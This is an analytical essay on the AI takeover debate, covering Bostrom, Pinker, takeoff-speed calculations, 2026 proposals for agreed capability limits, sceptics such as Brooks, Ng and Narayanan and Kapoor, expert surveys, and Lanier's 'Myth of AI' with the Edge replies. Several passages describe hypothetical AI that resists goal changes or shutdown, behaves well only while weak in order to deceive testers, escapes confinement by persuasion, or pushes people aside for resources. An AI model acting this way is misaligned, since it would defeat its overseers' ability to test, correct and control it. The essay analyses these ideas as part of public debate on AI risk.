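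The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It rules out the assumption that a machine must become kinder as it becomes more intelligent, but it does not show that a superintelligence is likely to have a strange goal. A system that has learned from human writing might well have more human goals than one built from scratch.

The second premise is that most final goals give a machine similar intermediate goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it extends Steve Omohundro's point about survival and resources, which Hawking cited on Reddit. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would also have reasons to stop people from changing that goal, to become more intelligent and to improve its technology. It would have reasons to get people out of the way too, because they need resources it could use and might switch it off.

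Like Hawking's version, this argument does not depend on malice. It also does not require the machine to be conscious. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because that makes winning more likely, whether or not the program feels anything.

A natural response is to give the machine a modest goal, such as making a million paper clips and then stopping. Bostrom replies that the machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. This objection applies well to a machine that maximizes its chance of success, whatever resources that takes. It applies less well to one that stops when it is reasonably sure, although Bostrom warns that even that machine might choose a drastic plan if that were the first good enough plan it found.

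The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this view entirely. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Bostrom's first premise is the same. Pinker adds, as a biologist did when questioning Hawking on Reddit, that people are competitive because natural selection made them so. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious by nature, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence.

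Pinker also calls stories about literal-minded machines "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rearrange matter and rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean.

Bostrom answers the point about mistakes by arguing that a machine may know exactly what its makers meant but still act on the goal they actually gave it. He answers the point about testing with what he calls the treacherous turn. A machine that is still weak has a reason to behave well while people are watching, because they would otherwise change it or switch it off. That reason disappears once the machine is strong enough to resist them, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of good behaviour later.

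This possibility is worrying, but it should not make all testing worthless. To deceive its makers from the start, a machine would have to understand its situation and plan ahead before they noticed that it could do either. If machines become more capable gradually, some will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and researchers could learn from these early failures, as Paul Christiano expects them to. Pinker's confidence in testing and Bostrom's distrust of it therefore depend partly on how quickly machines improve.

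Bostrom discusses two ways to control advanced AI. The first is to limit what a machine can do, for example by keeping it on an isolated computer or installing tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. He thinks such limits are useful for a while but unreliable against a superintelligence, which might find a flaw in the barrier or persuade someone to let it out. The second is to give the machine the right goals, which is hard to do by writing rules. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

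He therefore prefers to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This avoids listing every human value in advance, but it has the same difficulty as Good's docile machine, because people must first give the machine the goal of carrying out that instruction and interpreting it honestly.

### How quickly a machine could improve itself

Bostrom describes the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple equation:

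rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty

Effort, which he calls optimisation power, is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving the system. Difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance, is how much of that work each further improvement takes. The equation can be used to test Hawking's claim to the BBC that full AI would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate".

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and does all the work of improving itself. A more able system does more work, so let the effort each year be 0.7 times its current ability. If the difficulty stays at 1, ability grows exponentially, doubling about once a year and reaching e^7, or about 1,100, after ten years.

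Suppose instead that each improvement makes the next one easier, so that difficulty equals 1 divided by ability. The rate of improvement is then 0.7 times ability squared, and ability after t years is 1/(1 − 0.7t). It passes 3 within a year, reaches 50 after 1.4 years and becomes infinite a little over a week later. Ability can't actually become infinite, so at some point the equation would stop applying because a shortage of chips or electricity would slow the growth, but people would have very little time to react before then.

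If the easy improvements come first, the difficulty of improving further might rise with the square of ability. The rate of improvement is then 0.7 divided by ability, and ability after t years is the square root of 1 + 1.4t. After ten years, ability is only about 3.9, and the system is improving more slowly than it did at the start, even though it is almost four times as capable.

The table adds two cases in between.

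| How difficulty changes | Ability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/ability | 3.3 | Runaway at about 1.4 years | – |
| Stays constant | 2.0 | 33 | About 1,100 |
| Rises as the square root of ability | 1.8 | 7.6 | 20 |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 1.7 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Rises as ability squared | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

In this example, the system improves at an ever increasing rate only if difficulty rises more slowly than ability. Even then, growth need not be explosive. In the square-root case, the rate increases every year, but ability after ten years is 20, not 1,100. Good's argument that a machine could design better machines explains why effort would grow, but not how difficult the improvements would be.

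Bostrom thought that improving an AI might be easy at the critical stage. A system that could read well might quickly absorb a large library, and one that ran on a few computers might improve greatly if it got many more. He thought an intelligence explosion was less likely to take decades than to take years or less. Pinker gives a reason to expect improvement to be hard, since knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and faster computers don't speed up the rest of the world. This applies strongly to medicine, where researchers must wait to see whether patients recover, but much less to mathematics. AI research is somewhere in between, because ideas are quick to produce but testing them can take weeks on thousands of expensive chips.

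History does not settle the matter either. People have long used machine tools to make more precise ones without runaway improvement, but people did most of the designing, so design effort did not grow automatically with the tools. The equation also treats ability as a single number, and it is unclear what it would mean for one system to be 1,100 times as capable as another. The equation is therefore more useful for identifying someone's assumptions than for predicting dates.

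Supporters of control can make their case without assuming the fastest AI progress. If improving AI becomes steeply harder, researchers will have years to study each new system, and control will look more like ordinary engineering. If it becomes easier, they must solve most of the control problem in advance. Greater uncertainty about which will happen strengthens the case for starting early.

### Agreed limits on ability in 2026

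By the end of 2026, leaders of the companies building advanced AI were arguing that it was dangerous but controllable. OpenAI had written in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan for the company (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They wrote that automating everything would be dangerous and unfulfilling, and that people should keep deciding "what is worth doing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. They also raised the idea of an international body that could slow AI development. A few days earlier, their competitor Anthropic had called for the option to pause it.

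Altman and Pachocki expected that within a few years, AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. In Bostrom's equation, effort would then depend on the systems' own ability, as in the worked example. Their forecast does not specify the difficulty, so an international body could not tell from it whether it would have years or weeks to act.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

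Unlike a conditional ban, this plan would let companies move towards superintelligence in small steps, so researchers could test their safeguards on a system only slightly more capable than the last. This works only if progress is slow enough for the tests to finish between steps. Someone would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and a company that judged its own would have a strong interest in passing them.

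They would also have to measure ability. Altman and Brockman suggested a measure from Pachocki called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it can be compared across models if they divide up the same text in the same way.

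Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and rewards them for completing tasks, so it can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by training them to earn high scores on goals that people had specified. Wiener thought that specifying goals was where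 people were most likely to ask for the wrong thing.

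## The view that AI is a tool and no existential threat

Wiener feared that people would give powerful machines the wrong goals. In 2014 many AI developers thought this fear was misplaced, because the machines they knew had no real goals. They gave the public several reasons not to worry. Some of these, if true, would mean that machines could never take over, while others would mean only that nobody alive today needs to worry about it.

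### The replies of 2014 to 2016

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, replied less than three weeks after Musk's remark about summoning the demon. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought the Roomba had perhaps more will of its own than any other robot in use. It finds its way round furniture and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in the air flow. But it treats a person as another obstacle, and has no knowledge that houses exist or that it is there to clean them.

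UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) excerpts a December essay by Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni wrote that the alarm confuses intelligence with autonomy. He compared expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to make its own calculations. AI programs at the time could not even pass a fourth-grade science test. A month later, Etzioni signed the same open letter on safety research as Hawking and Musk, so he did not think such research was pointless.

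Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted comparison in an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it today. He was more worried about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison a year later but granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about.

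*Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in Fortune magazine in March 2015, quotes five doubters, but only three of them on machines escaping control. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the machine intelligence company Numenta, said there would be no intelligence explosion and no existential threat. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory, did not think people would lose control. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on us, though he did worry about trading programs crashing the economy. Of the other two, the economist David Autor was talking about employment, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson about who is responsible for what a drone does.

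In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists" of AI, who had come first among ten nominees with 27% of a public vote, according to ITIF (2016). Another nominee was the campaigners for a ban on killer robots, which Hawking and Musk had also supported. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Hawking nor Musk was a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. He objected that talk of demons would frighten policymakers and erode support for research. This objection does not address whether the warnings were true. It was also a poor forecast, since investment in AI has grown enormously. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* objected to the award itself, arguing that not all innovation is good.

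### Whether machines lack intentions

Brooks argued that an evil machine would need both an intention to do harm and an understanding of human motives, and the robots of 2014 had neither. This doesn't rule out a later danger, because future robots might have both. Etzioni's argument is stronger. If intelligence and autonomy are separate, people could keep making machines more intelligent and still use them as tools. Arthur Samuel had given Wiener a similar answer in 1960. The philosopher John Searle went furthest, arguing in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that computers are not conscious, so they have no real beliefs, desires or motives and could not set out to destroy anyone.

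MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from January 2015, argues that both men were attacking a film plot in which machines grow more human until they resent their masters. The machine Bostrom describes only has to be good at planning and at predicting the results of its actions. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, without any malice. Searle had also denied that the computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, literally plays chess. MIRI answered that someone whose life depended on a game against Deep Blue would care how good its moves were, not whether it met a definition of a chess player.

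This means Searle's argument is no reason for comfort. The same point is less effective against Etzioni's argument, because a calculator is not conscious either and nobody fears it. But companies have weakened Etzioni's argument by building AI agents that pursue an assigned goal through many steps with little supervision, because customers find them useful. He was right that intelligence does not produce autonomy by itself, but people have been adding autonomy on purpose. The agents that attacked government websites in 2026 did things their makers did not want, whether or not they had real intentions.

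### Whether full AI is centuries away

Brooks drew his best evidence from aviation. People had been flying winged machines for over a century, but engineers had only recently got one to land on a branch as birds do. Faster computers had helped, but the engineers first had to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks thought a dangerous AI would require much harder innovations than that, and most likely centuries of work. Ng made a similar point about learning. Translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

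Neither man denied that the danger might one day be real. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is very dangerous, classified dozens of sceptical arguments and put this one among objections about priorities. As an argument about priorities, it has some force, because it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. MIRI replied that safety usually lags behind capability. Learning that general AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI were 250 years away. But starting early helps only if the research fits the machines that people eventually build.

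Brooks was also inconsistent. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's and tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, yet he expected it to take centuries. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in a comment quoted by MIRI that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction. MIRI added that a well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that aeroplanes would come within 60 years, but not to be sure that they were centuries away.

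Progress has weakened this argument more than any of the others. In 2019 Aristo, a program from Etzioni's own institute, answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam. Brooks had written that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. Twelve years later, AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. He had also expected little of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, but today's leading models are based on it.

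He was more accurate about robots. He thought a dangerous AI would need hands or tools more dexterous than ours, although an AI does not need hands to break into a website. In November 2026, Robohub noted that the new report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, still listed embodied AI, which works through a physical body, as an open grand challenge.

### Whether intelligence can run away

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) called "intelligence" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. This makes it risky to ask when machines will reach human-level intelligence. If intelligence is many abilities, a machine that becomes much better at programming may stay poor at persuading people or repairing power lines.

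This is a good objection to the intelligence explosion as people usually picture it, with a single quantity rising rapidly. The uneven progress of recent years, with programming far ahead of robotics, fits Brooks's description. But the objection does not rule out an AI takeover. A machine that improved only at AI research could still speed up that research, and a few abilities might be enough to gain control of a great deal.

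AI researchers are divided on the argument for an intelligence explosion. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), described the argument to respondents in 2022 and 2023. In both years the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that it was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that machines would vastly surpass people in every profession within two years of matching them was only 10%. The estimate for within thirty years was 60%, which is consistent with slow progress.

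### Whether people will correct the faults

Hawkins wrote that people "can easily change direction should new existential threats appear". Horvitz expected them to act earlier, by being careful about how they use AI systems. Johnson's remarks support both men, since people decide which tasks to hand over and whether a machine is reliable enough to do them.

This argument has lasted best of those in these replies because it does not depend on AI staying weak. It denies the danger only if people notice a fault while they can still act. Events have partly supported it. OpenAI's training pause in 2026 is the kind of change of direction Hawkins expected, but it came after agents had misbehaved on other people's systems, so it is a better example of repair than of Horvitz's foresight. Supporters of a halt fear a failure that nobody could undo, and such repairs do not address that fear.

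### Whether the experts were worried

Writers who dismissed Hawking and Musk often said that people who knew the field were calm. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) observed that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, who had voiced similar concerns, had not worked much on AI. It then turned to the views of AI researchers, beginning with Etzioni's, though a few quotations cannot show what a whole field believes.

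Researchers disagreed about the risk of a takeover long before 2014. In 1973, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Among those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey first published in short form in 2014, reports Michie's result. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, people who had attended one on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted both conferences.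 They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the results would be in the long run.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of a bad outcome | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
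| General intelligence conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

"Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe. The overall figure of 18% owes much to people who had attended conferences on general intelligence. They sent in over two-fifths of the replies and were the most likely to take the subject seriously. The most cited authors gave a much lower figure, 8%, but that is still surprisingly high for people who were supposedly unworried. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) sensibly relied on the most cited authors when it discussed the warnings by Hawking and Musk.

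Those figures come from 29 of the 100 people asked, and the rest may have thought differently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. None of the three expected such machines later than the average for their group, but three answers are very little evidence.

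In March 2016 Etzioni ran his own survey, for which he wrote to 193 fellows of the main American AI society. Of those who replied, 67.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never come. He reported this as evidence that experts did not see a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They added that over half of the most cited authors in Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They were right about Etzioni's survey, since people can worry about something they expect to be decades away.

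The research group AI Impacts has since run four much larger surveys, writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, and also when they will be able to do every occupation. The newest survey, from December 2024, was published only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results.

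| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Median chance of extinction or similar loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. A quarter put it at 25% or more. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew on.

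Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey and linked it with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. People worried about AI might well be more willing to take part in the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it does not show that people who have hardly thought about the risk can estimate it.

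The wording of the questions also greatly affects the answers. In the 2024 survey, the dates for machines doing every task and every job are 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years ahead, while those asked for the chances in fixed years put it 34 years ahead. Estimates also vary between groups. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

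Surveys of AI researchers are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Building AI does not make people good at predicting the next century, and Yampolskiy notes that it does not make them experts on AI safety either. But the surveys are good evidence of what researchers think, and they refute the claim that only outsiders worry. One result also supports the sceptics. In 2023, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

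Opinion has moved furthest on whether full AI is possible. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9% thought it impossible, and 22.3% thought it already existed. The gap is large, though the questions differ and the newer sample is small.

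### AI as normal technology

Today, the argument that AI is a tool cannot assume that AI is weak. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoided that assumption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they meant that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that it will change society over decades. They counted electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word did not mean unimportant.

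"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of better AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption. A new model can appear in months, but hospitals, courts and factories change their habits slowly, particularly where mistakes can kill. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their factories around them, which took decades. Slow adoption also gives people time to find faults.

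Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains have improved. On this view, people should watch how much power they give machines, and they can limit it with audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a machine with a badly chosen goal would get the chance to ruin the world, because it would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

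This is a more careful version of Hawkins's argument that people will change direction. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the obvious objection, since a machine that behaved well only while it was weak would pass those early trials. Restricted permissions would still limit what it could do afterwards, but only if companies in a hurry kept the restrictions in place. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that developers of self-driving cars with poor safety records had tended to fail, but those cars were on public roads, where everyone could see the problems.

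In November 2026 the two men and Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, restated the position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They grant that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they no longer offer Brooks and Ng's reassurance. They still think that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on people and organisations than on what the machines can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. They want stronger institutions and a society better able to withstand harm from AI.

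They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. This is the hardest case for their view, because the slow spread of AI through hospitals and courts offers little protection against automated research inside an AI company, which can adopt its own inventions the day it makes them. If progress there still depends on open-ended judgement that AI lacks, or on experiments that take months, people would have time to respond. If most of the work is programming and tests with checkable results, AI is already strong at it.

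## Lanier's view that both camps share a myth

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is powerful but argue that people can stay in charge of it. Jaron Lanier raises a more basic objection in "The Myth of AI". He thinks that people who welcome a machine takeover and people who dread it have both mistaken a collection of useful programs for a new kind of being, and that this mistake does harm whether or not a takeover comes.

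Lanier is a technology industry insider. He was a pioneer of virtual reality, has worked at Microsoft since 2006, and was chief scientist of the company whose purchase brought Google into face recognition. John Brockman of Edge writes in his introduction that Lanier stopped by, thinking about news reports on Hawking and Musk, and talked for an hour without interruption. The essay reads like a talk, with one main argument and several loosely connected complaints.

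### The argument step by step

Lanier says that a subculture of technologists, the richest and most influential in the field, has long believed that certain programs are equivalent to people and that computers will inevitably become better than people and take over. In his account, the people horrified by this never question either belief and object only to the prospect of computers taking over.

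Lanier names nobody in this subculture, but Moravec and Sutton both expected machines to succeed humans. The belief that programs are people has also spread well beyond engineers. James Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (2026) describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours with the chatbot Claude and asked what it was like to be Claude. Claude replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life. Dawkins then gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and its comments moved him to answer, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

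Lanier separates two things that people call AI. The first is a set of techniques, such as face recognition, which he loves and wants people to develop further. He says it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. The second is a story in which these techniques are leading to a superior form of life. He calls this story a fake, and suggests that AI is more of a threat as a fake than it would be if it were real.

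His reason is that people who believe in the fake lower their guard and tend to accept it when a program tells them what to watch or whom to date. Suppose a thousand people watch a film because a service suggested it. The service records a thousand choices in the film's favour and suggests it to more people. Those choices partly reflect the viewers' taste and partly the service's own influence, and Lanier says nobody can tell how much of each. He expects the result to be mass incompetence, not the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

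Lanier overstates this a little. A company could withhold its suggestions from a random sample of customers and compare their choices with everyone else's. But outsiders cannot run that test, and even the customers in the sample would hear about films from friends who had followed the suggestions.

Lanier also thinks the story damages science, because people in computing talk as if they nearly understand the brain, when nobody knows how it represents most kinds of thought. Some reply that knowledge is growing exponentially, so full understanding must be close. Lanier answers that a traveller who is speeding up still can't say when he will arrive if he doesn't know how far he has to go. This is a good answer to anyone who predicts a date from a growth curve, as Moravec did.

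### The translators

Lanier says that for three decades researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that they could match new documents, phrase by phrase, against a huge collection of existing human translations. The results were imperfect but usable, and Lanier thinks this was a great benefit to the world.

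The method needs a constant supply of human work because slang and current events change every day. Companies therefore keep collecting examples from translators, millions of them by Lanier's estimate, who don't know about it and receive nothing. Meanwhile, the translators' pay and prospects decline. The translation service still needs their work, unlike cars, which didn't need buggy whips, so the common reply that nobody should have preserved the buggy-whip industry doesn't apply.

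Lanier argues that free services are not enough compensation for the translators, because people need formal benefits such as wages, savings and property. A musician who lives from one performance to the next, for example, earns nothing on the day a child falls ill.

In the past, Lanier writes, people who served what they took to be the needs of a god were in fact supporting the god's priests. Anyone who thinks of a translation program as a being with its own abilities will likewise overlook the translators and the company that profits from them. He compares this to telling labourers that they are building the pyramids for a deity.

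The dependence on human work is real, and it has grown since 2014 because chatbots learn from enormous quantities of human writing. It is less clear that the myth is why translators go unpaid. A company could accurately describe its service as a statistical digest of other people's translations and still pay the translators nothing, if the law allowed it. The myth may make this easier to excuse, but translators would need bargaining power even if nobody believed the myth.

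### The assassination drones

Lanier addresses the takeover late in the essay, through a thought experiment. Someone works out how to print small, cheap drones that kill people. In one version, terrorists or disaffected teenagers print so many that nobody can find them all. In the other, an AI takes over the printers and does the same thing. He asks whether it makes any difference who controls the printers.

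Lanier thinks it makes almost no difference whether AI controls the drones. In his view, the danger comes from the actuator, the device that acts on the physical world, and a random process controlling enough drones could do as much damage. Society therefore has to find ways to keep people from doing harm with such devices, which is an uncomfortable political task. He accuses technologists of fantasizing about AI to avoid it.

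Controls on dangerous devices would help against both kinds of attacker. But Lanier's conclusion depends on his assumption that the AI does exactly what the teenagers do. Police can arrest teenagers, and threats of punishment deter some of them. An AI that could copy itself to other computers, or find new weapons after losing the first ones, would be a different problem even if it began with the same drones. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* compares his claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence.

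It is also hard to limit what counts as an actuator. A program that can send messages can pay or persuade people to act for it, and one with internet access can reach machines that nobody thought of as weapons. Lanier added that no AI was good enough to run such an attack "for the time being", which was true in 2014 but could stop being true.

### What Hawking and Musk had asked for by then

According to Lanier, Hawking and Musk believed that artificial intelligence was an existential threat and "must be stopped". Musk did consider it an existential threat, but neither man had called for it to be stopped. When Lanier's essay appeared on 14 November 2014, they had asked only for research, care and some oversight, and Hawking's BBC interview was still eighteen days away.

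Lanier later partly corrects himself. He complains that talk of a takeover describes the end of human agency, then grants that it is also a call for more human agency, "so in that sense maybe it's functional". The second description is fairer to what Hawking and Musk were doing.

The error matters because Hawking and Musk showed little sign of holding the two beliefs that Lanier attacks. Neither had said that programs are people. Hawking and his co-authors came close to assuming that superior machines will arrive, but they treated disaster as something people could learn to avoid. Like Moravec, both men believed that machines may one day be more capable than humans. Lanier's remarks about the brain show that nobody can say when that might happen, as Hawking soon said himself, but they don't show that the belief is a myth.

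### The replies on Edge

Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words, and Edge lists eighteen contributors. Several attacked arguments that the more careful worriers did not use. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that the whole case seemed to rest on Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip. MIRI answered that it did not rely on such a curve, since most parts of AI have no easy measure of progress to plot. It added that many of its own researchers, and Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the most-cited scientists in Bostrom's survey, who gave median dates of 2024 for a 10% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

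The writer Kevin Kelly asked why an AI would reprogram itself so that nobody could alter it, since he saw no advantage in doing so. MIRI replied with Bostrom's point about instrumental convergence, but in a footnote it allowed an exception for a machine that strongly trusts whoever is changing it to do so better than it could itself. MIRI assumes that a superhuman AI would never trust humans this way. Much of the hope for control lies in that exception, because a machine whose goal was to do what people want would have a reason to let them correct it.

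Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, was less dismissive than some others on Edge. She agreed with Bostrom that both the benefits and the perils were real, and expected ethicists, lawyers and scientists to settle slowly what smart machines should do.

The most substantial reply came from Stuart Russell, who had co-written that spring's article with Hawking. "Of Myths and Moonshine" takes its title from Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, who dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to answer Rodney Brooks, who had said dangerous AI was centuries away, and concluded that a breakthrough may come only hours after an expert's denial.

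The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that this is common. Anyone could answer it with a list of breakthroughs that experts promised and nobody delivered. The gap was also longer than Russell's phrase suggests. Szilard had the idea within a day, but didn't demonstrate the release of neutrons from uranium until March 1939, more than five years later. Russell concluded only that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster is enough to justify concern.

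Russell's concern is a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a goal that people have specified badly, not one that becomes conscious and evil. He argued that if a system is optimising a function of *n* variables, and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reprinted this argument as a description of its own position.

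Suppose a machine that nobody could mistake for a person divides 100 units of river water between a factory and some farms, and the factory's output is the square root of the water it gets. If the machine is programmed only to maximise the factory's output, it gives the factory all 100 units, for an output of 10. The last unit raises output by just half a per cent, but the machine still takes it from the farms because they aren't part of its objective. If the farms' harvest followed the same formula and counted equally, the best division would be 50 units each.

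The effect depends on the variables competing. A machine has no reason to change something that makes no difference to its goal. But land, energy and money are useful for almost any goal, so such competition is probably common. Russell added that a capable system connected to the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. This also answers Lanier's point about actuators.

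Russell wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence, and to treat this as part of the job, as fusion researchers treat containment. In 2016 Russell and Allan Dafoe compared such work to that of nuclear engineers, who can study meltdowns without forgetting that electricity is useful.

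Russell's reply therefore refutes Lanier's claim that alarm about AI depends on mistaking programs for people. He did not try to answer the argument about translators.

### Scholars on religion and the thinking machine

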